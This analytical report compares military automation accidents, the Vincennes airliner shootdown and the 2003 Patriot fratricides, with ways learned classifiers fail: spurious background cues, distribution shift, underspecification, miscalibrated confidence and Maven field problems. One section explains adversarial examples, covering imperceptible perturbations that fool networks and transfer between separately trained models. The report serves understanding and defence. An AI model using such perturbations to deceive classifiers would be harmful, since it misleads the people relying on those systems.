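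The reuse of the number is therefore documented, but its effect on the crew has been inferred. Some of the crew's recollections fit that inference well. Two men remembered a speed of about 450 knots, which the A-6 reached but the Airbus never did on its way in. Another remembered an altitude of 12,000 feet at a distance of 25 miles, which was close to the A-6's altitude but more than 3,500 feet off the Airbus's.

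The timing fits less well. According to the inquiry, the altitudes Rogers heard were correct until about 06:53:45, and the false reports came later. Track 4474 disappeared from the system 40 seconds after the operator called it up, so it was probably gone before the false reports began, though the investigators had to estimate some of their times. Anyone reading the display properly would also have noticed a range of 110 miles.

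Dotterway tried to strengthen the case with statistics. Across the recorded data, the correlation between altitude and range is almost perfect (−0.997) without the five-second reading of 4474 and weak (−0.293) with it. This shows that the reading belongs to a different aircraft, as the investigators had already recorded, but not that anyone passed it to Rogers. The operator at that console might have settled the matter, but Dotterway found no recollection from him in the published report. She claimed only a "strong possibility" that the reading came from the A-6.

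Retellings have since become more confident. *The Fog of War* (Cox, 2018), written by the Navy's chief historian, presents the track-number mix-up as fact. Fogarty had written that no track crossover occurred, but he meant only that no two aircraft carried the number 4131 at once. He did not rule out that an operator looked up the abandoned number. Reuben Pitts, who led the analysis of the Aegis data for the inquiry, thought much of what people had written about the incident was wrong. Johns Hopkins APL (2009) announced a talk in which he would rebut several myths, but the announcement does not name them, so it is not evidence for or against the track-number account.

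The evidence does not allow a firm choice between the two explanations. The confusion of range and altitude better explains the last half-minute, and the wrong track may have led some of the crew to think before then that the aircraft was descending.

Matt Jaffe, a systems engineer at RCA, the company that built Aegis, asked in the mid-1970s for a display that might have prevented the error. According to *Machine Failing*, he wanted the consoles to show how fast an aircraft's altitude was changing, and fought with his boss over it. Without such an indicator, operators had to compare readings taken at different moments. The Airbus rose from 12,370 to 12,950 feet in the 22 seconds before launch, but a single reading could not show that it was climbing.

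Whether the indicator would have saved the airliner depends on which mistake the crew made. If a crew member was misreading the altitude on the correct track, an upward arrow beside it would have shown him that the plane was climbing. If he had called up the A-6 instead, the arrow would have pointed down and reinforced his mistake, because that aircraft really was descending. In that case, an alert that the track number had changed would have helped him more.

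### Three friendly aircraft in 2003

During the invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries were involved in three incidents with friendly aircraft. On 23 March (22 March in some accounts), one shot down a British Tornado and killed its crew of two. Two days later, a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16. The pilot believed he was under attack and destroyed the battery with a missile, but nobody was hurt. About a week after that, a Patriot shot down a Navy F/A-18 and killed the pilot.

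*Machine Failing* counts these as three of the Patriot's 12 engagements in the war, while Hawley (2017), in *Patriot Wars*, counts two of 11 engagements. The figures are probably compatible. The nine real missile attacks and the two shootdowns make 11, and counting the F-16 incident, in which the Patriot did not fire, makes 12.

John Hawley is an engineering psychologist who worked on the Patriot for the Army from the late 1970s. He describes a semi-automatic mode, in which the system fires only if an operator approves, and an automatic mode, in which it fires unless an operator stops it. The logic for the automatic mode came from Safeguard, a 1970s system for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space, where there were few friendly aircraft to hit. The Patriot operates lower down, where the sky is more crowded, and Hawley considered the logic too "brittle" for those conditions,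 meaning that it could not reliably handle unusual or ambiguous situations. When the Army first fielded the Patriot, it told crews not to use automatic mode, but it reversed that policy after the Gulf War of 1991, in which crews had used the mode against Scuds.

In 2003 the Army expected heavy missile attacks that did not come. According to Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications*, a Pentagon advisory panel called the Defense Science Board counted nine missile attacks in the first 30 days that Patriots might have had to counter, against 41,000 aircraft sorties. When aircraft outnumber missiles by this much, even a very accurate classifier can produce a large share of false alarms. At a hypothetical error rate of one sortie in 10,000 mistaken for a missile, there would be about four false warnings alongside nine real ones, so nearly a third of the warnings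 would be false. The two actual shootdowns amount to about one for every 20,000 sorties.

The computer misidentified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on a radar's signals. A fast jet approaching a battery resembles such a missile in that both fly towards the radar. According to *Machine Failing*, testers had found before the war that the Patriot could confuse the two, but nobody corrected the problem or taught crews about it. The crew believed the computer's identification and fired in self-defence. They had about a minute to decide, according to the British Ministry of Defence's inquiry, which Ding quotes.

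Other safeguards had failed too. A transponder reply could have identified the Tornado as friendly, but the crew received none because either the aircraft's transponder or the battery's receiver failed. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew had only a radio relay through another battery. Brookings, citing the British inquiry, reports that this left them without a full picture of the airspace. The inquiry also blamed the way the Patriot classified targets and the rules for firing it.

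Unlike Aegis, the Patriot software gave its crew a wrong answer. But none of these causes was a coding error like the one at Dhahran. The program seems to have correctly applied its rule for recognising missiles, and the rule also fitted a friendly jet. This is another flaw in the requirements, so a programmer who checked the code against the rule would not have found it.

The weakness in identifying friendly aircraft was also well known. The Defense Science Board reported in 2005 that it had shown up in training exercises, and was "puzzled" that nobody had pushed for a robust fix. Pilots disliked flying near Patriots because the radars so often locked on to them, which may help explain the F-16 pilot's reaction.

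A precaution contributed to the loss of the F/A-18. After the Tornado was shot down, commanders wanted a second look before any launch, so they had batteries put their launchers on standby while the computers stayed in automatic mode. Operators at a battalion headquarters then saw what appeared to be a ballistic missile on their screens. It was a false track created by interference between radars, which can happen when Patriot radars close to each other follow the same aircraft. The officer in charge ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." Because the batteries were in automatic mode against missiles, the first launcher to become ready fired. According to Hawley, the officer meant only to prepare, and either did not know or had forgotten that the batteries were in that mode.

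A 2019 report by the Center for Naval Analyses, which Brookings cites, gives a different version, in which the computer recommended firing and an operator approved without checking the information himself. In Hawley's version nobody decided to shoot, so the remedy would be different. His version is more detailed, and he studied the shootdowns for the Army, so it probably deserves more weight. An Army board recommended reprimanding the officer for not aborting the missile in flight. Hawley thought this was unfair and attributed it to hindsight.

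### Three theories of why it happened

The sociologist Charles Perrow used the term "normal accident" for one that arises from unforeseen interactions in a complex, tightly coupled system. Such a system is complex because its parts affect one another in ways the operators cannot anticipate, and tightly coupled because one step follows another too quickly for anyone to intervene. It needs central control because trouble spreads fast, and local control because only people on the spot understand what is going wrong. It cannot fully have both, so accidents are inevitable in the long run.

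The F/A-18 shootdown fits this theory best. Two radars, each working normally, together indicated a missile that did not exist. Keeping launchers on standby and using automatic mode were each reasonable, but in combination they meant that an order to get ready had the effect of an order to fire. The Vincennes case fits if the track-number account is right, because that account depends on the odd coincidence that a distant aircraft had the airliner's old number at that moment. Jeffrey Ding objects in *Machine Failing* that designers should have foreseen trouble from a computer that changes track numbers without alerting anyone. The Tornado shootdown fits poorly, because testers had already found the danger. The theory also has a general weakness, since an investigator can find some unexpected interaction after almost any accident in a complicated system.

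High reliability theory is based on organisations that handle dangerous technology with few accidents, such as the crews of American aircraft carriers and nuclear submarines. Researchers credit their record to habits of studying their own mistakes, listening to experienced people whatever their rank, and giving authority to whoever knows most about the problem.

The crew of Vincennes did badly by this standard. Rogers had moved his best air-defence officer to a seat beside him, which left an inexperienced man as coordinator. The operator who reported the descent then took a leading role because he thought the coordinator was weak. At 06:51, when the tapes show the aircraft was still about 30 miles away, an officer jumped up and told Rogers that it might be commercial. Rogers raised a hand to acknowledge him, and the engagement continued. Aboard Sides, a simpler ship, Commander David Carlson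 judged that the same aircraft was no threat. Cox writes that Carlson thought it was an airliner but did not tell the crew of Vincennes, because he assumed that a ship with Aegis had a better picture than he did.

However, the theory recommends relying on experienced front-line operators, and that habit made things worse. The air-defence adviser trusted them over the data on his own console. He testified that he had served with these men, knew them to be reliable and had no reason to doubt them.

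Hawley blames the Patriot shootdowns on the Army, which he says trusted automation naively and trained crews as if supervising a machine were much like controlling it by hand. In 1992 he drafted a paper warning about automation in air defence, and he argued with the developers of the system and its training, without effect. These are failures of an organisation to learn, as high reliability theory would predict. Ding replies that better crews would still have had very little time, and little information with which to overrule the computer.

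Ding's own theory is that such accidents start earlier, with how armed forces buy software. American military projects have usually followed a "waterfall" sequence, in which officials fix the requirements, a contractor designs and writes the program, and operators try it near the end. By then, changing the basic design costs too much. He argues that this leads to accidents in three ways: it produces confusing displays, developers miss some hazards because they do not know how crews will use the system, and crews report other hazards too late for them to be corrected.

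On Aegis, Ding cites Jaffe's account that RCA wrote a requirements document and sent it to the Navy, which came back for one meeting of a few hours. The official inquiry into the Vincennes shootdown did not mention RCA. Three weeks after the shootdown, the General Accounting Office published a critical report on weapons testing. It was based on interviews from September 1987 to March 1988, before the accident, so hindsight cannot have shaped them. The report listed many limits on the Aegis tests, including a land-based facility that could not fire real missiles. At sea, according to another of Ding's sources, simulated attacks came from a predictable direction, and crews could often guess when one was about to start.

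Of the cases here, the Tornado shootdown supports Ding's argument most strongly. Testers knew that the Patriot could mistake aircraft for missiles, and training exercises had shown that it was poor at identifying friendly aircraft. The Army went to war without fixing either problem, so no unforeseen interaction was needed to cause the accident. Ding finds the same pattern in the destroyer USS John S. McCain, which hit a tanker in 2017 after its crew lost track of which station was steering, killing ten sailors. The Navy had not consulted its own usability specialists about the ship's touch-screen controls, and crews later said they overwhelmingly preferred mechanical ones.

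There are two objections to Ding's theory as an account of the Patriot. First, Ding cites Hawley against the procurement process, but Hawley describes a decision that the Army took long after it had bought the system. The contractor supplied an automatic mode, and the first instructions forbade its use. Poor procurement had made the mode all-or-nothing, but commanders in an organisation that had grown overconfident later chose to rely on it. Second, all three accidents that Ding studies involved waterfall projects, so they cannot show how often such projects end safely. He did make the test harder for his own theory by deliberately picking accidents that other scholars had used to illustrate the rival ones.

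Ding's comparison case only partly fills this gap. During the evacuation of Kabul in August 2021, the US Air Force planned flights with software from Kessel Run, an in-house team that develops programs in short cycles with constant user feedback. When the surge of flights overloaded the program, the team repaired it within 12 hours, and the operation moved more than 120,000 people. But the case covers scheduling software in a single 17-day operation, and Ding acknowledges that it does not establish safety over years of use.

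The three theories overlap. Bad procurement can give a crew a system too complex to understand, and a poorly trained crew will then be slow to notice the problem. None of the theories depends on who or what wrote the decision rules, which is the important point for deciding whether learned systems are different.

### What can these cases prove about learned systems?

Ding's argument for continuity is roughly that military AI will reach the forces as software, and that much the same officials and contractors will be responsible for it. Their way of working has produced confusing displays and left known hazards in place, even where the code did what its programmers intended. He concludes that learned systems will inherit these problems unless the process changes. He grants that AI will also bring new risks, and treats past accidents as a foundation for understanding military AI.

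None of his cases involved a learned component, so they are limited evidence about learned systems, but they do show that familiar causes are enough for a disaster. If the Navy had installed a neural network on Vincennes to classify aircraft, the large screens would still have lacked an altitude reading, and an operator could still have shouted that the aircraft was descending. Even a perfect network would not have helped if Rogers's adviser had trusted his colleagues over it. So anyone who attributes a future accident to machine learning has to rule out these older causes first.

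Learned systems could fail through bad displays and ignored test results, as older software has, and also in other, worse ways. The Vincennes and Patriot cases cannot rule this out. They also cannot show what share of future accidents the older causes will account for, or whether the remedies for those causes will be enough.

The same limit applies to writers on the other side. Brookings uses the Patriot's 2003 shootdown of a Tornado to introduce a warning that AI will bring "new and novel types of mistakes". But the Patriot ran hand-coded rules, so Ding could use the example just as well. If a crew's trust in a wrong label counts as a new kind of error, that error had already occurred by 2003 without machine learning.

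The shootdowns weaken one argument for a difference in kind, which is that learned systems lack an explicit specification. Aegis had detailed requirements, and the investigators found that it met them, but the Vincennes still shot down an airliner, killing 290 people.

The evidence on tracing causes gives less support to the view that learned systems fail in the same way as older software. Despite second-by-second recordings and weeks of testimony, nobody has established for certain why the crew of Vincennes reported that the airliner was descending. But that dispute is about what people saw and said, and the tapes showed within weeks what the computer had done. If a neural network had labelled the Tornado a missile, the British inquiry could still have found the missing communications equipment and the silent transponder. It would also have had to explain why the network produced that label,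 and we can't learn from accidents with hand-coded software whether it could have.

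## How can a learned system fail when its code is correct?

If a neural network had labelled the Tornado a missile, the British investigators could have checked every line of its program and found nothing wrong. The code that runs a network mostly multiplies the input by the weights, adds up the results and outputs the label with the highest score. The same code can separate tanks from trucks or cats from dogs, depending on the weights. Correct code can therefore output a wrong label, even if the training examples had correct labels and the training procedure worked as intended.

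Training looks for weights that make the average error on a set of labelled examples as small as possible:

average error = (1/n) × [ℓ(f(x₁), y₁) + … + ℓ(f(xₙ), yₙ)]

Here x₁ is the first image, y₁ is its correct label, f(x₁) is the network's answer, and ℓ measures how far the answer is from the label. Engineers then measure the error again on held-out data, meaning examples from the same collection that they kept out of training. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) describes this check as a contract about average performance on future data from the same source, so the contract does not cover data from anywhere else.

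The buyer wanted a system that recognises tanks. Nobody wrote down the features that make something a tank, such as its turret, tracks and gun, and the formula includes none of them. The labelled images take the place of a written requirement, and training will use any pattern in them that lowers the average error.

### A rule that gets 95 percent

Suppose a network has to tell tanks from trucks, and each image contains two cues. The vehicle's shape indicates the right answer 80 percent of the time. In the training data, the background does so 95 percent of the time, because most of the tanks stood on grass and most of the trucks on tarmac. The cues err independently of each other. The army then uses the system in a place where both kinds of vehicle park anywhere, so the background is right only half the time. For 1,000 images, the results are as follows.

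| | Training data | New place |
|---|---|---|
| Both cues right | 760 | 400 |
| Only the background right | 190 | 100 |
| Only the shape right | 40 | 400 |
| Both cues wrong | 10 | 100 |
| **Correct if the rule follows the background** | **950** | **500** |
| **Correct if the rule follows the shape** | **800** | **800** |

The shape and background cues disagree in 230 training cases, and the background is right in 190 of them. No way of combining the two cues does better than following the background, so successful training produces a rule that does this. The rule is also 95 percent accurate on held-out images, because they come from the same collection. In the new place its accuracy is 50 percent, no better than a coin toss, while following the shape would still have given 80 percent. The program does not crash, and an engineer who reviews it will find no line to correct.

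### Distribution shift

A distribution shift is a difference between the data a system was trained on and the inputs it receives in use. Researchers have measured one that resembles the tank example in images from synthetic aperture radar, which builds pictures of the ground from radar echoes. They usually test networks on MSTAR, a public set of 1990s radar images of ten military vehicles, and networks now score about 99 percent on it.

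Shaya (2026), in *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, blanked out the middle of every MSTAR radar image, vehicle included, and trained a modern network on the narrow frame of ground that was left. The network still identified the vehicle correctly 73.3 percent of the time, compared with 10 percent for guessing. All the MSTAR scenes are flat grassland, but Li, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering and Explaining the Non-Causality of Deep Learning in SAR ATR*, note that the height, density and moisture of the vegetation affect its radar echo. They also estimated that the ground around the vehicle accounted for 27 to 50 percent of the image's contribution to the correct answer in the eight networks they examined. The network with the best test score had the highest share.

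According to Shaya, radar researchers had already warned in 2004 and 2005 that recognition methods were exploiting the background in MSTAR. Two decades later, Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) found in *ATRNet-STAR* that more than half of the studies in the field still relied on MSTAR. They collected a replacement dataset, with 40 types of civilian vehicle in five kinds of scene. Shaya trained networks on its two plainest scenes, sandstone and bare soil, and tested them on scenes of factories, city streets and woodland.

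| What the network received | Accuracy in the training scenes (%) | Accuracy in new scenes (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Whole image | 96.8 | 22.8 |
| Background only | 75.6 | 6.9 |
| Vehicle only | 94.7 | 30.8 |

Removing the background raised accuracy in new scenes by 8 points, so the network had been using a cue that was misleading there, as in the tank example. But the background explains only part of the drop, because accuracy still fell by 64 points with the vehicle alone. The background may have caused some of that drop too, since the "vehicle only" images show a square 80 pixels wide and a typical vehicle fits inside 45. The training data were also narrow, with 29 of the 40 vehicle types appearing only on sandstone. Shaya's paper is a single-author preprint, but its result for whole images is consistent with those of Liu and colleagues, whose networks scored between 12.9 and 33.6 percent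 on the same split.

Bigger models and more data have not removed the problem. Shaya repeated the tests with a network that other researchers had first trained on about 180,000 radar images. It relied on the background 4 to 6 points more than a network first trained on ordinary photographs, and it also failed in the new scenes. *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (2026) covers systems trained on pictures together with text. In one of its tests, each type of car usually appears with a certain background and certain nearby objects. Larger models did 2.6% better on average on a standard photograph test, but 4.2% worse on the group of cars they found hardest.

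Some evidence suggests that better training data helps. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) tested 15 models that answer questions about images on 124 kinds of misleading pattern, and the best got 37.1 percent right. The researchers built the test from questions that one model, GPT-4o, had got wrong, so the test exaggerates how often such errors happen in ordinary use. Further training on artificial examples of these patterns raised the score to 78.4 percent, and the improvement seemed to carry over to patterns not in the examples.

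Hand-coded systems have a close counterpart to this failure when they are used outside the conditions they were designed for. The Army used the Patriot this way when it relied on automatic-mode logic written for Safeguard's emptier skies. That history suggests that poor performance in unfamiliar surroundings is not a new risk. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) instead treats it as a risk that sets AI weapons apart from earlier autonomous ones. The paper gives the hypothetical example of a targeting model that was trained in forests and misidentifies vehicles in a desert.

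Learned systems differ from older software in how engineers find out which conditions matter. Anyone could compare the running times and target speeds that the Patriot's designers had planned for with those in Saudi Arabia. Simmons-Edler and colleagues describe brittleness as including failures caused by changes that a person would expect to be irrelevant. A commander would probably ask whether a system had encountered this type of vehicle before, but might not think to ask about the moisture of the grass.

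### Underspecification

In the tank example, the wrong cue fit the training data better. Suppose instead that shape and background are each right 95 percent of the time. A rule based on shape and a rule based on background then score the same on the training data and the held-out test, but in the new place the shape rule is right 95 percent of the time and the background rule 50 percent. Training can produce either rule, and an arbitrary detail can decide which one the army receives. D'Amour and colleagues call this underspecification, meaning that the same procedure and data can produce many systems that score equally well but behave differently elsewhere.

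To look for it, the researchers trained 50 copies of a standard image network on the same photographs with the same code. The copies differed only in the random seed, the number that sets the starting weights and the order of the examples. On the ordinary test, they averaged 75.9 percent with a standard deviation of 0.1 points, so they were interchangeable on that measure. On coarsely pixelated versions of the test pictures, the average fell to 19.7 percent and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points, more than twenty times the original spread. A copy's ordinary score gave almost no indication of how it would do on the pixelated pictures.

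The effect depends on the kind of change. On new photographs showing familiar objects in unusual positions and settings, the copies averaged 25.9 percent and differed by only 0.2 points, but they made mistakes on different pictures. Two copies gave different answers for about half of these photographs, compared with a quarter of the ordinary ones from the same categories.

D'Amour and colleagues distinguish underspecification from cases like the original tank example, in which the best-scoring rule is the wrong one and every copy should fail in the same way. Shaya's radar results look mostly like such a case. Accuracy fell by 74 points in the new scenes, where the results of three training runs differed by less than a point. But small choices in training also affected the radar results. Liu and colleagues found that the network first trained on radar images beat the one first trained on photographs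 in the new scenes, by 19.5 percent to 16.5. When Shaya trained the same two designs with different settings, the one first trained on photographs did better, by 22.8 percent to 16.8.

Underspecification also occurs in models small enough to read in full. D'Amour and colleagues show it in a textbook epidemic model with two adjustable numbers, the transmission rate β and the average length of an infection D. Early in an outbreak, the case counts determine only the growth rate, β − 1/D. An infection with β = 0.3 per day and D = 10 days grows at 0.2 per day, and so does one with β = 1.2 and D = 1. Both fit the early data perfectly. According to the model's equations, about 30 percent of the population would be infected at the peak of the first epidemic and 1.5 percent at the peak of the second. People wrote those equations and can read every term, but the early data fit more than one pair of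 values for β and D.

A similar problem can arise in hand-coded software when the specification has a gap. Two contractors who work from the same document may handle an unmentioned case differently, and both programs may pass the acceptance test. But each contractor's decision is in the code. A programmer who compiles the same source code twice also expects the same behaviour both times, whereas training twice on the same data can produce two systems that behave differently in the field.

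### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly, often too slightly for a person to notice, to make a network give the wrong answer. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued that the alterations work because they change patterns that people cannot see but that do help to identify objects. Many researchers had taken these errors for flukes of training that a better method would remove.

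Their main experiment used CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories, and went as follows:

1. They took each training photograph and picked a wrong category for it, for example "cat" for a picture of a dog.
2. They altered the picture slightly until an ordinary network classified it as a cat. It still looked like a dog to a person.
3. They labelled it "cat" and did the same with the rest, which gave them a training set in which almost every label looked wrong.
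4. They trained a new network on this set and tested it on ordinary, unaltered photographs.

If the alterations had been meaningless, the new network should have done no better than guessing, which gets about 10 percent right. It got 63.3 percent right when the researchers had picked the wrong categories at random, compared with 95.3 percent after normal training. In a harder version, they labeled every dog a cat and likewise gave every other category a fixed wrong label, so visible shapes consistently pointed to the wrong answer. The network still got 43.7 percent right.

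The invisible patterns must therefore carry real information about the categories. Training a network only to reduce its average error does not stop it from using them. According to Ilyas and colleagues, an alteration designed for one network often fools a separately trained one because both have learned the same patterns. For a military, this is another source of common-cause failure. Buying networks from two suppliers may give less protection than it seems to, even if the suppliers share no code.

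The title of the paper claims more than the experiment shows. Ilyas and colleagues concede in a footnote that another researcher, Preetum Nakkiran, constructed adversarial examples that do not use such patterns, so some of them may be bugs after all. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020), a philosophical paper, accepts that the patterns are useful predictors, but it also reports that people shown adversarial images could often guess which label a computer would give. The patterns may not be entirely foreign to human eyes. Researchers still disagree about the explanation, and *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) offers another one in its title. (Superposition means that a network stores several features in the same set of neurons.)

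Hand-coded rules can be exploited too. A military pilot who knew that the radar rule in the earlier example had a 500-knot threshold could fly at 499 knots and appear on the screen as civil. But the pilot has to change something that the programmer chose to measure, and anyone who reads the rule can see why the trick works. Attackers also break ordinary programs with small, strange inputs, but an engineer can usually point to the mistake in the code that let them in. No attack on hand-coded software combines an invisible change, a large effect and correct code. It is less certain how much this difference matters in battle, because Ilyas and colleagues altered pixel values directly, while an enemy would have to produce the effect on a real vehicle, through a real sensor and at some distance.

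### Confident error

A network usually gives a score with its label, and a crew might treat a low score as a warning. This works only if the scores are calibrated, which means that labels with a score of 0.8 are right 80 percent of the time. Engineers check this by sorting the labels into groups by score and comparing the average score in each group with the share of labels that are correct.

In the tank example, the network loses its calibration when it is moved to a new place. When shape and background agree in the training data, the answer they give is right in 760 of 770 cases, so a well-calibrated network gives a score of 0.99. When they disagree, following the background is right in 190 of 230 cases, and the score is 0.83. In the new place the network keeps giving the same scores because its weights have not changed, but it is now right 80 percent of the time when the cues agree and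 20 percent when they don't. Its average score is 0.91 and its accuracy is 50 percent. Both scores are above 0.8, so a crew ordered to distrust any score below that would get no warning.

Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, tested this on real networks. They distorted photographs in 16 ways, such as blurring, each at five strengths. As the distortion increased, accuracy fell and the confidence scores became less reliable. A common remedy is to rescale the scores until they match the accuracy on a held-out set. This worked well on images similar to that set, but it worked less well as the distortion increased. The researchers also gave images without digits to networks trained to read digits, and most methods still produced answers with high scores.

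The most reliable method under heavy distortion was an ensemble, in which engineers train several networks with different random seeds and average their scores. Five networks gave most of the benefit. Ensembles use the differences that D'Amour and colleagues found. Separately trained copies disagree more on unfamiliar pictures, so averaging their answers lowers the score. The method helps less when all the copies have learned the same misleading cue, such as the background, because they would then agree on a wrong answer.

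Even a carefully checked test score may not hold in a new setting. D'Amour and colleagues compared two networks that detect eye disease from photographs of the retina and differ only in their random seed. The networks' calibration was nearly identical for the four camera types in the training data but clearly different for a fifth.

More data can make the warning problem worse. In one of Shaya's experiments, the network was trained on all 40 vehicle types at a radar angle of 15 degrees but only 30 of them at 60 degrees. At 60 degrees it recognised those 30 types 68.6 percent of the time, so a user would have had some reason to trust it. It recognised the other ten only 9 percent of the time, compared with 22.4 percent for a network trained on no vehicles at that angle. It labelled nearly 90 percent of the images of those ten types as one of the 30. The network had apparently learned to classify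 any vehicle at 60 degrees as one of the types it had been trained on at that angle. Shaya calls these identifications confident, but the experiment counted only the names, not the scores.

Hand-coded software can fail without warning, as it did for Alpha Battery's crew at Dhahran, although Simmons-Edler and colleagues include undetected errors among the failures they do not expect from traditional automation. Still, learned systems lack one of the signs that revealed the F-22 failure. The F-22 pilots lost their navigation outright, whereas a network outputs a label for any image of the right size, even if the label is wrong.

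Ordinary code around the network can sometimes supply the warning. Shaya found that accuracy depended mainly on the gap between the radar's angle and the nearest one in the training data, averaging 57 percent at a gap of 15 degrees, 39 at 30 and 26 at 45. A few lines of hand-written code could check, for each vehicle type, how close the nearest training images are and pass doubtful cases to an analyst. This works because a sensor on the aircraft measures the angle and someone knew that it mattered, and a check for the wrong kind of grass would be harder to write.

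### Did any of these networks violate a requirement?

In most of these cases, the networks met their builders' written specifications. Kroll and Berzins explain that a specification can either list the correct output for each input or set rules that a program must follow. A labelled data set is a very incomplete specification of the first kind. It gives the correct output for some thousands of images and for no others, so a network that misidentifies a tank in new terrain does not violate it. If the contract required 95 percent accuracy on held-out images, the network in the tank example met that requirement.

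The tank classifier still failed its users, so this is a requirement flaw in the sense of Avižienis and colleagues. The Tornado shootdown also involved one. The Patriot's rule was a substitute for "recognise a missile", much as the images are a substitute for "recognise a tank". Learning therefore did not create the gap between what people want and what they manage to specify, which comes partly from the task.

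A buyer can also write stricter requirements, such as a minimum score in every type of terrain where the army expects to fight, or a score that falls to the level of guessing when engineers blank out the vehicle. The networks that Shaya tested on MSTAR would fail the second requirement badly. For adversarial examples, the buyer can require that no change smaller than a stated size alters the network's answer for any image. Because this requirement applies to each image separately, a single image could violate it, as a single wrong calculation violates the specification of a navigation program.

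Each of these demands addresses a weakness that someone has already thought of. Even together, they do not fully specify "recognise a tank", and engineers use learning for this task largely because nobody has been able to write that requirement as rules.

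## What do recorded failures of learned systems show?

In laboratory tests, learned systems often fail on unfamiliar inputs and give high scores to wrong answers. Public accounts of a few military failures of this kind come from press reports and officials' remarks, and are far less detailed than GAO's audit of the Patriot or the inquiry into the Vincennes shootdown. The best evidence comes from a civilian accident in 2018, when an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. The car's software kept changing its label for her and discarded her earlier positions each time.

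### Why the military record is thin

Simmons-Edler and colleagues list 26 AI-enabled military systems from public sources, 14 already deployed. Much of what the public knows about failures concerns one of these, Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that began by recognising objects in drone video. Most of that information comes from Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter who spoke to Maven's first chief every Friday for a year and wrote a book about the project.

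Secrecy is one reason for the shortage. The US government will not say which AI systems it uses in war or how well they work, as Jon Bateman, who once worked at the Pentagon, complained to Manson in *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026).

Military failures of this sort also seldom lead to a public inquiry, unlike those in civil transport. After a Waymo driverless car hit a student, who reported minor injuries, in Santa Monica, California, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) began an investigation, and the federal road-safety regulator opened its own in January 2026. The military inquiries into Dhahran and the Vincennes shootdown followed many deaths, but an image-recognition system that fails to detect a tank may leave no sign that anything went wrong.

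The known cases are a biased sample because somebody noticed each of them. They can show that certain failures happen, but not how often, and they probably make failures look easier to notice than they are.

### Maven in Somalia and Ukraine

Maven's first algorithm reached the Middle East in December 2017. A week into its trials, it was identifying people, vehicles and types of building with about 80 percent accuracy, according to Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven*.

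The version the team took to a base in Somalia did badly at first, according to Manson's *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare* (Hendrix, 2026). The algorithm assessed each video frame separately, so it could detect an object in one frame and miss it in the next, which made its markers flicker. It also marked everything it recognised, and it was hard to connect to the military's older computers. The analysts found the markers distracting and soon stopped using them.

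The Maven team then sent someone who understood the analysts' work to sit with them and adjust the display. One decision was whether to mark a person with a box or a blob, since a blob might hide a weapon on his shoulder. The algorithm later picked out someone hiding in bushes whom no analyst had seen. But Manson says Maven remained "extremely shonky" for years.

The learned model caused the uneven detections, but much of the trouble in Somalia came from ordinary software and design. A few lines of code can steady a flickering marker, for instance by showing it only after the model has found the object in several consecutive frames.

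Ukraine is a clearer case of bad training data. When Russia invaded in February 2022, American forces in Europe set up a cell to find Russian targets with Maven. According to Bateman and Manson, its algorithms were not adapted to Ukraine, snow or tanks. The Americans gathered more satellite images, pressed technology companies to retrain the algorithms overnight, and used the long column of tanks heading for Kyiv as training data. The algorithms then began to detect objects.

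*Point, click, destroy*, a review of Manson's book, mentions another difficulty, Russian tanks with their turrets blown off. It also reports that, in a similar move, models' success rate fell from 70 percent in Afghanistan to 30 percent in the Philippines, where people walked in front of green jungle instead of dusty yellow ground. These figures are hard to compare with the 80 percent from the Middle East because "success" could mean several things, such as the share of people found or the share of markers that were right.

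Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that wants Congress to regulate military AI, gives a slightly different account of what happened in Ukraine. It says the training images came mainly from Afghanistan, and that the Americans were using Maven to monitor refugees when they realised it did not work. The group's source is a podcast, CSIS's *Inside Project Maven and AI-Powered Warfare with Katrina Manson*, so its account does not independently confirm Manson's.

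The group argues that the algorithm worked as designed on inputs it was not designed for, so this was not a failure in the way a bug is. That is probably right, since nobody has reported a mistake in the code. But the same description fits the Patriot's automatic mode in 2003.

The group also uses Ukraine to support a stronger claim, that neither operators nor the system can flag such errors in real time. The case is poor evidence for this because, by the group's own account, it became clear that Maven was not going to be useful, and the Americans then collected new images. But they noticed poor overall performance, which is easier to notice than a single wrong label.

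Retraining did not solve every problem. Kyiv Independent's *NYT Project Maven AI having mixed results on Ukraine's battlefields* summarises a New York Times report from April 2024, two years into the war. The people running the project were still struggling to get "21st-century data into 19th-century trenches", which sounds like a problem of communications and equipment as much as of image recognition.

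### The Air Force's figures

In December 2021 Major General Daniel Simpson, a senior Air Force intelligence official, described a test of an experimental target-recognition program. Defense One reported his remarks in *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*. At first the program worked with a sensor that viewed one surface-to-surface missile at an oblique angle. It then received data from a different sensor, used to look for several missiles from almost directly above.

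On the second set, Simpson said, the program was accurate "maybe about 25 percent of the time". He was more worried that it "was confident that it was right 90 percent of the time". He said the Air Force had given the algorithm the wrong training data, and he did not blame the algorithm itself.

This is the military case closest to the laboratory results, because the program's confidence stayed high while its accuracy collapsed, as with the network in the invented tank example. The change of angle may explain much of the drop, since Shaya's radar networks also did worse the further the angle was from those in the training data.

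The evidence is still thin. Simpson gave rough figures in a talk, without giving the number of images or defining accuracy. His 90 percent could be the program's average score or the share of answers it scored highly. The test also changed the sensor, the angle and the number of missiles at once, so his account doesn't show which mattered most.

According to Defense One, armed forces may have plenty of overhead imagery but very little from other angles, because they had no use for it on the battlefield. An air force also cannot photograph more Russian or Chinese missiles as easily as a car company can photograph more pedestrians. Researchers increasingly use artificial images to make up for the shortage of suitable data.

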